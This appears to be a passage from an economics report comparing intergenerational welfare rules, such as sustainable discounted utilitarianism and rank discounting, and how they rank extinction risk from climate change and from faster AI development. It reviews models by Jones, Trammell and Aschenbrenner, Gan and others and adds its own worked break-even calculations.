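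A case with two people and two equally likely histories shows the difference from ex post evaluation. Under one policy, each history contains one rich and one poor person. Under the other, both people are rich in one history and both are poor in the other. Asheim and Zuber treat the policies as equally good, since each produces the same line of possible people. Someone who dislikes inequality and judges each history separately prefers the second policy, because neither of its histories contains inequality.

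Asheim and Zuber defend pooling by arguing that a possible catastrophe should affect how much inequality we accept elsewhere. If some people may end up destitute, helping them takes priority over narrowing gaps between people in the better histories. For anyone who rejects this, they suggest applying the critical-level rule to each history and averaging the results. *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2015) characterized a family of rules of this second kind. These rules take, for each history, the level that would be as good as the history itself if everyone had it, and average those levels over histories.

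To study extinction, Asheim and Zuber assume that population stays constant until humanity dies out and that each generation has the same probability π of surviving. Generation t then exists with probability πᵗ, and its weight approaches πᵗ as k approaches zero. The Stern review used this kind of extinction risk to justify its utility discount rate of 0.1 percent a year. With a positive k and rising well-being, later generations lose weight both because they may not exist and because they rank higher. For example, if π is 0.9 and e^(−k) is 0.8, the second generation has 74 percent of the first's weight, compared with 90 percent from extinction risk alone. If later generations are poorer, their lower rank can raise their weight while the extinction risk reduces it.

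How the rule ranks extinction therefore depends on whether life is getting better or worse. The table gives the welfare of two generations, the second of which may not exist, with c = 0 and e^(−k) = 0.5. The scores are multiplied by k so that the weights on an endless line would add up to 1.

| Chance that the second generation exists | First has 4, second has 10 | First has 10, second has 4 |
|---|---|---|
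| 100% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 3.46 | 4.71 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Extinction makes things worse if the second generation would be better off than the first, but improves them if it would be worse off, even though a life at a well-being level of 4 is well worth living. Asheim and Zuber call it "a stark conclusion" that raising the risk of extinction may be an improvement when well-being falls over time, because a higher risk gives more weight to the earlier, better-off generations.

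A weaker discount makes the problem less severe when there are two generations, but not when there are many. With c = 0, adding a new worst-off generation is an improvement only if its utility exceeds the welfare score of the other generations. If e^(−k) is 0.9, one generation with utility 10 has a score of 1, so adding a second with utility 4 is an improvement. Forty generations, each with utility 10, have a score of 9.85, so adding a forty-first with utility 9.8 would make things worse.

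Asheim and Zuber reply that the alternatives have drawbacks too. They prove that no complete ranking can satisfy the Mere Addition Principle together with egalitarian equivalence, a version of Pigou–Dalton for people with equal probabilities of existing, and a preference for any population with lives worth living over any population without them. They also suggest that the results would favour survival more if a generation's well-being included its concern for its descendants. This would probably help, but would make the value of future people depend on whether present people care about them.

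The rule is also neutral about risks to the number of people. If everyone has the same well-being, ten billion people for certain are as good as an even chance of twenty billion or none. Likewise, ten billion people for 100 years are as good as one billion for 1,000 years, if each life lasts the same time. The formula does not treat the end of humanity as a special kind of loss.

Climate economists often stop the calculation at a distant date, but these rules require an adjustment for the generations that come after it. Suppose that well-being has settled at a constant level by the final date and that N generations are expected to live at that level. Asheim and Zuber show that the modeller must then multiply the final generation's probability by N. Without this step, the final generation takes up too little of the ranking from worst-off to best-off, and people who are better off than that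 generation get too much weight. Their correct weight approaches zero as N grows.

The other difficulty is time consistency, which is harder to achieve here than under ex post SDU. To keep to the original plan, later generations would need to know both how well off past people were, as under the earlier version of the rule, and how well off people would have been in histories that never happened. Asheim and Zuber consider collecting this information in an updating formula, but the formula may be too complex for real decisions. Alternatively, the first planner could predict what later generations will do and choose the best plan they will follow.

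### Climate models in which humanity can die out

Applied work on extinction has used simpler rules. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017) added a risk of extinction to RESPONSE, a climate-economy model similar to DICE. The annual probability of extinction is 0.1 percent while warming stays below 1°C, and rises by a fixed amount, b, for each further degree. They tried values of b from one in ten million to one in a hundred. After a century at 2°C of warming, the chance of survival would be 89 percent if b is one in 10,000, and 33 percent if it is one in a hundred.

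For each possible date of extinction, they multiplied average welfare by N^a, where N is the total number of people who had lived by then. This gives average utilitarianism when a is 0 and total utilitarianism when a is 1. They then averaged the results over the possible dates, which makes this an ex post method. Discounting came only from the risk of extinction and the value placed on population size, not from how late people lived.

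They compared business as usual with policies expected to limit warming to 3°C or 2°C. In a test without ordinary climate damage, business as usual was best under total utilitarianism with η = 2 only if warming did not affect the risk of extinction. An increase in that risk of one in ten million a year per degree of warming was enough to justify the 3°C policy. The table includes ordinary damage and shows the smallest value of b they tested at which the 2°C policy was best.

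| Weight on population size | η = 1.5 | η = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Intermediate (a = 0.5) | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Full (a = 1) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

Such small risks matter because extinction removes every later generation, and in this model those generations are much richer. Méjean and colleagues had to run the welfare calculation for 10,000 years, because a shorter horizon left out most of the benefit of survival and could make the model wrongly favour business as usual. Cutting emissions would stop being worthwhile only in the extreme case where each degree of warming added more than 50 percentage points to the annual risk, since there would then be little future left to protect.

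Méjean and colleagues acknowledge that there is hardly any empirical basis for the 0.1 percent baseline, which they took from the Stern review, and the evidence about b is no better. Their results therefore show how little risk would justify strict policy, but give no reason to believe that the risk is that high. The model also allows for extinction but not for gradual loss of population, and it treats ordinary damage as certain.

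Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) found in the published version, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, that low inequality aversion and a preference for large populations usually favour the strictest policy. The effect of inequality aversion (η) can reverse, however, because a higher η reduces both the welfare loss from cutting consumption today and the benefit of adding rich generations in the future, and either effect can be larger.

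*Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023) considers a collapse that sharply reduces both population and consumption per person. If there is a very small risk of such a collapse, strict climate policy is best when inequality aversion is either low or high. Higher inequality aversion gives less weight to ordinary damage, which falls on rich generations, but more weight to the collapse. A stronger preference for large populations also justifies stricter limits on emissions, though it makes almost no difference when inequality aversion is very low or very high.

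## How the rules rank faster AI development

Economists have modelled AI much like catastrophic climate change, except that the dangerous technology is also the source of growth. Faster development makes later generations richer if it goes well, but it could also cause human extinction. The main published models either use expected discounted utility or report risk separately from welfare, so they don't show how SDU or the other hybrid rules would rank faster development.

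### Trading growth for survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, set out the basic trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simpler model, society chooses how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g of 10 percent, but carries a risk h of 1 percent that everyone dies. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and any survivors keep the same consumption for ever. With the utility of death set at 0, expected welfare is proportional to

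e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

h × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, in multiples of a year's consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer. With these numbers, society should keep using the AI until v(c) reaches 10. How long that takes depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

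| η | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on, because 2 percent times 6 is 12 percent, which is already more than 10 percent. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

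His second model follows growth over time. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, but adopting AI brings a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the break-even risk, above which society should refuse the technology. The effective discount rate is 2 percent a year, half of which comes from ordinary mortality.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
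|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little to a life that is already good. This limit doesn't apply to the gains from longer lives. The effect of a lower discount rate therefore depends on whether AI also reduces mortality. With η = 2, infinite consumption and unchanged mortality, cutting the effective rate to 0.55 percent lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the same cut raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent.

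Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found a similar dependence on η in a model where the risk of extinction rises with consumption. When η is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

Jones's simpler model exaggerates the value of AI by assuming that there is no growth without it. An online follow-up, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when AI is not in use. In one case this shortened the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. The follow-up also tested a six-month pause that would lower the annual risk by 5 or 10 percent of its level. The pause usually reduced welfare slightly because it delayed growth. It raised welfare only when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk by the larger amount.

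### Spending on safety

Jones later asked what society should pay to make AI safer, assuming that someone will build it anyway. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he counts only the discounted lifetime utility of people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per capita.

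The best level of safety spending also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's entire output would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of output on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

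Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other uncertain quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or hard to reduce. Including one future generation of the same size as the present one raises optimal spending in the baseline case from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output. So the case for substantial spending doesn't depend on any rule for comparing generations, but the optimal amount does depend on the rule.

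### When speed lowers the total risk

Jones's first two models treat life without AI as safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) instead assume that existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, threaten humanity. They suppose each level of technology carries its own annual risk. The danger from a level is that risk multiplied by the years society spends there, so moving faster through every level reduces the total danger.

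For example, a century at an annual risk of 0.1 percent carries a total risk of 9.5 percent. If society gets through the same stage in fifty years, the total risk falls to 4.9 percent. A society that stops partway through faces the risk forever and eventually dies out.

Faster growth can also improve safety policy. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a planner who maximises expected discounted utility spends a larger share of output on safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls. If η is above 1, it falls fast enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. In a simulation with η = 1.5, a discount rate of 2 percent and a current risk of 0.1 percent a year, this chance is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

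The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than having them. If every experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If running many at once is more dangerous than running them one by one, doing them faster can raise it. In the 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Growth below that rate reduces both consumption and safety.

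The 2024 results come with two conditions. The acceleration has to be balanced across technologies, since advancing a dangerous one without the matching protections can raise the risk. The additional benefit from safety spending also depends on governments responding well. Neither condition is assured for AI, where a few companies could advance one technology much faster than the rest of society adapts.

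Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this narrower problem in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). An AI company divides its growing supply of computing power among serving customers, developing stronger models and researching safety. Both operating the current model and moving to a stronger one carry risk. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks for all later models.

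Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The chance of permanently losing control of AI during that time is 75 percent. In one alternative, the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and can use the rest for safety.

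This lowers the risk to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the main scenario assumes. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Gan doesn't combine the risk and the loss to customers into a single measure of welfare. The 75 percent is much higher than most estimates. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent.

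### One choice under several rules

No published work seems to apply SDU, rank discounting or the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion to AI. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviewed the economics of AI and found that economists in the field generally judge outcomes by output, productivity, income, consumer surplus or expected utility. The calculations in the rest of this section were therefore made for this report.

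Suppose slow AI development gives successive generations utilities of (1, 2, 3, 3, …). Fast development gives (1, 4, 4, …) if it succeeds. If it fails, the second generation still has 4, but nobody lives after that. If we count extinction as a utility of 0 forever, the failed path is (1, 4, 0, 0, …).

With δ = 0.8, the DU scores are:

- slow path: 0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.64 × 3 = 2.44
- successful fast path: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.40
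- failed fast path: 0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 0.84

Success is worth 0.96 more than the slow path, and failure is worth 2.56 less than success. The break-even risk is therefore 0.96/2.56, or 37.5 percent. The next table gives the results for the other rules, using θ = 0.5 for the mixed criterion.

| Rule | Slow | Fast, success | Fast, failure | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DU | 2.44 | 3.40 | 0.84 | 37.5% |
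| SDU, ex post | 2.44 | 3.40 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Rank discounting, ex post | 2.44 | 3.40 | 0 | 28.2% |
| SDU, ex ante | 2.44 | 3.40 | – | 30.0% |
| Mixed criterion, ex post | 1.72 | 2.20 | 0.42 | 27.0% |
| SDU, ex post, missing generations without weight | 2.44 | 3.40 | 2.33 | 90.0% |

The failed path scores 0 under SDU, as the Depletion stream did. DU counts the second generation's utility of 4, so failure is less bad under DU.

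The ex ante calculation uses the expected stream (1, 4, 4(1 − p), 4(1 − p), …), where p is the risk of failure. The second generation is better off than later generations are expected to be, so it gets no weight. Welfare is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 4(1 − p), which equals 2.44 when p is 30 percent.

The mixed criterion is slightly more cautious than SDU here. All three paths start with a generation at 1, but extinction lowers the minimum to 0, and the rule counts that drop as well as the loss of discounted utility.

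The last row shows that the result depends heavily on how extinction is modeled. If missing generations have no weight, the failed path contains only two generations. Their weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 5/9 and 4/9, which gives a score of 2.33, not far below the slow path's 2.44. If humanity lasted one generation longer, the failed path would score 2.77, and the rule would rank fast development higher even if extinction were certain. Putting the risk into the generations' weights instead makes SDU match DU at 37.5 percent, because utility never falls along the path that survivors follow.

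Asheim and Zuber's rule for pooling people from all histories allows even more risk. Suppose that the critical level is 0, each generation counts as one person, weight falls by a fifth with each place in the ranking, and humanity lasts for 1,000 generations if it avoids extinction. Fast development is better unless the risk of extinction exceeds about 99.6 percent. Even a 0.4 percent chance of survival leaves four expected later generations at 4, and more would add little because they would come later in the ranking and get less weight.

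These results also depend on how good the worst lives are compared with extinction. If every living generation had 5 more units of utility while extinction stayed at 0, the gain from faster development would be the same but extinction would destroy more utility, so the break-even risk would fall to 16.7 percent under DU and 11.4 percent under ex post SDU. Jones's limits for η = 2 and 3 are also low because people who already have good lives risk losing much more than growth can add.

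### Catastrophes that come late

In the example, a failure ends humanity after the second generation. The next table shows what happens if the disaster comes later and everyone from the second generation until then has 4. Extinction again counts as 0, and all the calculations are ex post.

| Last generation to live | DU | SDU | Mixed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 46.9% | 28.2% | 31.5% |
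| 5 | 73.2% | 28.2% | 41.5% |
| 6 | 91.6% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| 7 | Over 100% | 28.2% | 52.2% |

If generation 7 is the last, DU ranks certain extinction above the slow path, because six generations at 4 produce more discounted utility than an endless future that settles at 3. Under SDU the date of extinction makes no difference, since every history that ends in extinction scores 0. Rank discounting gives the same results as SDU.

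The discount factor δ also affects the break-even risk less under SDU than under DU. With extinction after the second generation, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the break-even risk from 75 to 30.6 percent under DU, but only from 30 to 26.8 percent under SDU.

In Jones's more realistic second model, DU and SDU give the same result when extinction is immediate, because both value extinction at 0 and consumption never falls in the other histories. With η = 2 and 10 percent growth, both allow an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. The results differ if people enjoy the rapid growth for a while before AI kills them. DU's limit rises to 13 percent if this happens after 50 years and 35 percent if it happens after 100. Beyond about 152 years, DU ranks certain extinction above giving up the faster growth. SDU's limit stays at 4.9 percent however long the delay.

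SDU also weakens Jones's exception for AI that extends life. In his model, lower mortality raises welfare mainly by increasing the number of people alive, which SDU doesn't count as a gain because it measures utility per person. For η = 2, halving mortality therefore raises the limit from 4.9 to only 5.4 percent under SDU, compared with the 29 percent that Jones finds. An evaluator who measured each generation's utility over whole lifetimes would value longer lives more.

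Permanent disempowerment might leave people alive but poor. If a failure in the original example leaves everyone from the third generation onwards with 0.5, the break-even risk is 42.9 percent under DU and 33.1 percent under SDU. Both rules rank this outcome as less bad than extinction. But if missing generations have no weight, SDU permits a 90 percent risk of extinction and only a 33.1 percent risk of leaving these survivors. Anyone who thinks a life at 0.5 is worth living has a strong reason to reject that way of treating extinction.

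### Why SDU is the more cautious rule against a safe, rising path

More generally, suppose that the slow path is certain and utility on it never falls. If SDU and DU use the same utility function and discount factor, and both treat extinction as a fixed level of utility, SDU never accepts a gamble that DU rejects.

The proof takes three steps, for paths on which utility stays within fixed limits:

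1. SDU and DU give the slow path the same score, because utility on it never falls.
2. SDU's score for any possible outcome of the gamble is at most DU's score for that outcome, so its average score is also at most DU's average.
3. If DU rejects the gamble, DU's average is below the slow path's score. SDU's average must then be below it too, so SDU also rejects the gamble.

The result also holds for ex ante SDU. DU's score for the expected stream equals its average score over the outcomes, and SDU's score for that stream can't be higher than DU's.

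Rank discounting has the same property because it agrees with DU when utility never falls, and moving the largest weights to the worst-off generations can't raise a stream's score. The mixed criterion lacks this property. DU gives (1, 3, 3, …) a score of 2.6 and (2, 2.7, 2.7, …) a score of 2.56, but the mixed criterion ranks the second stream higher because its poorest generation has a utility of 2 instead of 1. If fast development helped the poor first generation in this way, the mixed criterion could rank it higher when DU and SDU did not.

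The theorem implies that if continued slow progress is safe, SDU gives no new reason to take an AI risk that DU rejects. This conclusion does not follow if the slow path is dangerous or leads to a decline.

### When SDU favours speed

Suppose a society can develop AI slowly and live comfortably for two generations by running down its natural resources, after which everyone is poor. The utilities of successive generations are then (4, 4, 1, 1, …). Alternatively, the society can invest heavily in AI now and give every generation a utility of 2, which halves the utility of the first two generations and doubles that of all later ones.

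| Rule | Slow path (4, 4, 1, 1, …) | Fast path (2, 2, 2, …) | Choice without risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DU | 2.08 | 2 | Slow |
| SDU | 1 | 2 | Fast |

DU ranks the slow path above fast development even if AI is perfectly safe. SDU gives no weight to the two comfortable generations on the slow path. Under SDU, fast development scores twice as high as the slow path, and it remains the better choice as long as the risk of an outcome worth 0 is below 50 percent.

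DU would rank the fast path without risk higher here if the discount factor δ were above about 0.816, while SDU's ranking would be the same for any δ.

Other dangers can also remove the slow path's advantage. If extinction is valued at 0, a path's SDU score is its score without disasters multiplied by its chance of permanent survival. In the original example, fast development is therefore better if its chance of permanent survival is at least 2.44/3.40, or 72 percent, of the slow path's.

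Suppose slow development leaves a 50 percent chance of a war or pandemic that ends humanity after generation 10, and successful AI would remove this danger. SDU then permits an AI risk of up to 64.1 percent, compared with 43.8 percent under DU, which gives the later disaster much less weight than the early AI disaster. SDU permits a higher AI risk than DU once the chance of the later disaster under slow development exceeds about 16 percent.

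This supports part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. If a faster path raises the chance of permanent survival by 1 percent of its current level, SDU welfare also rises by 1 percent, even if the disasters it avoids are centuries away. DU would give most of that benefit very little weight.

### What each side can take from the calculations

People who want to slow AI development can use SDU to argue that a catastrophe doesn't become acceptable merely because it would happen far in the future. As with climate policy, they can argue this without defending a near-zero discount rate.

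In Jones's second model with η = 2, delaying AI by a year reduces welfare by about 0.2 percent, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of immediate extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. With logarithmic utility, the required reduction is about 0.7 points. If extinction would come a century after adoption and η is 2, the required reduction is about 1.4 points under DU but still only 0.2 under SDU.

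Gan's scenario favors delay even more strongly, if one accepts its figures. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 25 percent at full speed and 92 percent with a year of safety research first. If losing control of AI has a value of 0, SDU would favor full speed only if the fast future were worth at least 3.7 times as much as the delayed one. Starting a year earlier is very unlikely to make that much difference.

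Supporters of faster development can reply that these calculations leave out the danger of waiting. If a year's delay carries the 0.1 percent risk of extinction that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, it has to reduce the AI risk by about 0.3 percentage points, instead of 0.2, to be worthwhile. A delay that produces little safety knowledge might not achieve that. SDU also gives supporters a strong argument wherever slow progress would leave later generations poorer than people today.

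A more basic objection is that the cautious use of SDU depends on treating missing generations as worse off than anyone who has lived. Even then, SDU ranks neither fast nor slow development above the other if a constant risk will eventually end humanity.

Faster growth can reduce some dangers that existing technology creates, if progress leads to a safer state. But according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised paper, it increases the danger of developing new technology when that danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Popular accounts can miss this weakness in the case for speed. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) takes from their work the lesson that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," although it also quotes the paper's explanation of how faster growth can increase risk.

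Faster AI alone does not have the same effects as broad technological progress. A supporter of faster AI has to show that it would reduce other risks by more than the risk it adds, and soon enough to matter. The benefits also have to reach the generations living through the change, because SDU gives little protection to a generation that becomes poor just before a prosperous future. Spending on safety avoids some of the conflict between speed and safety, since it can make a given rate of progress less risky. Jones's results support such spending even for people who care only about those alive today.
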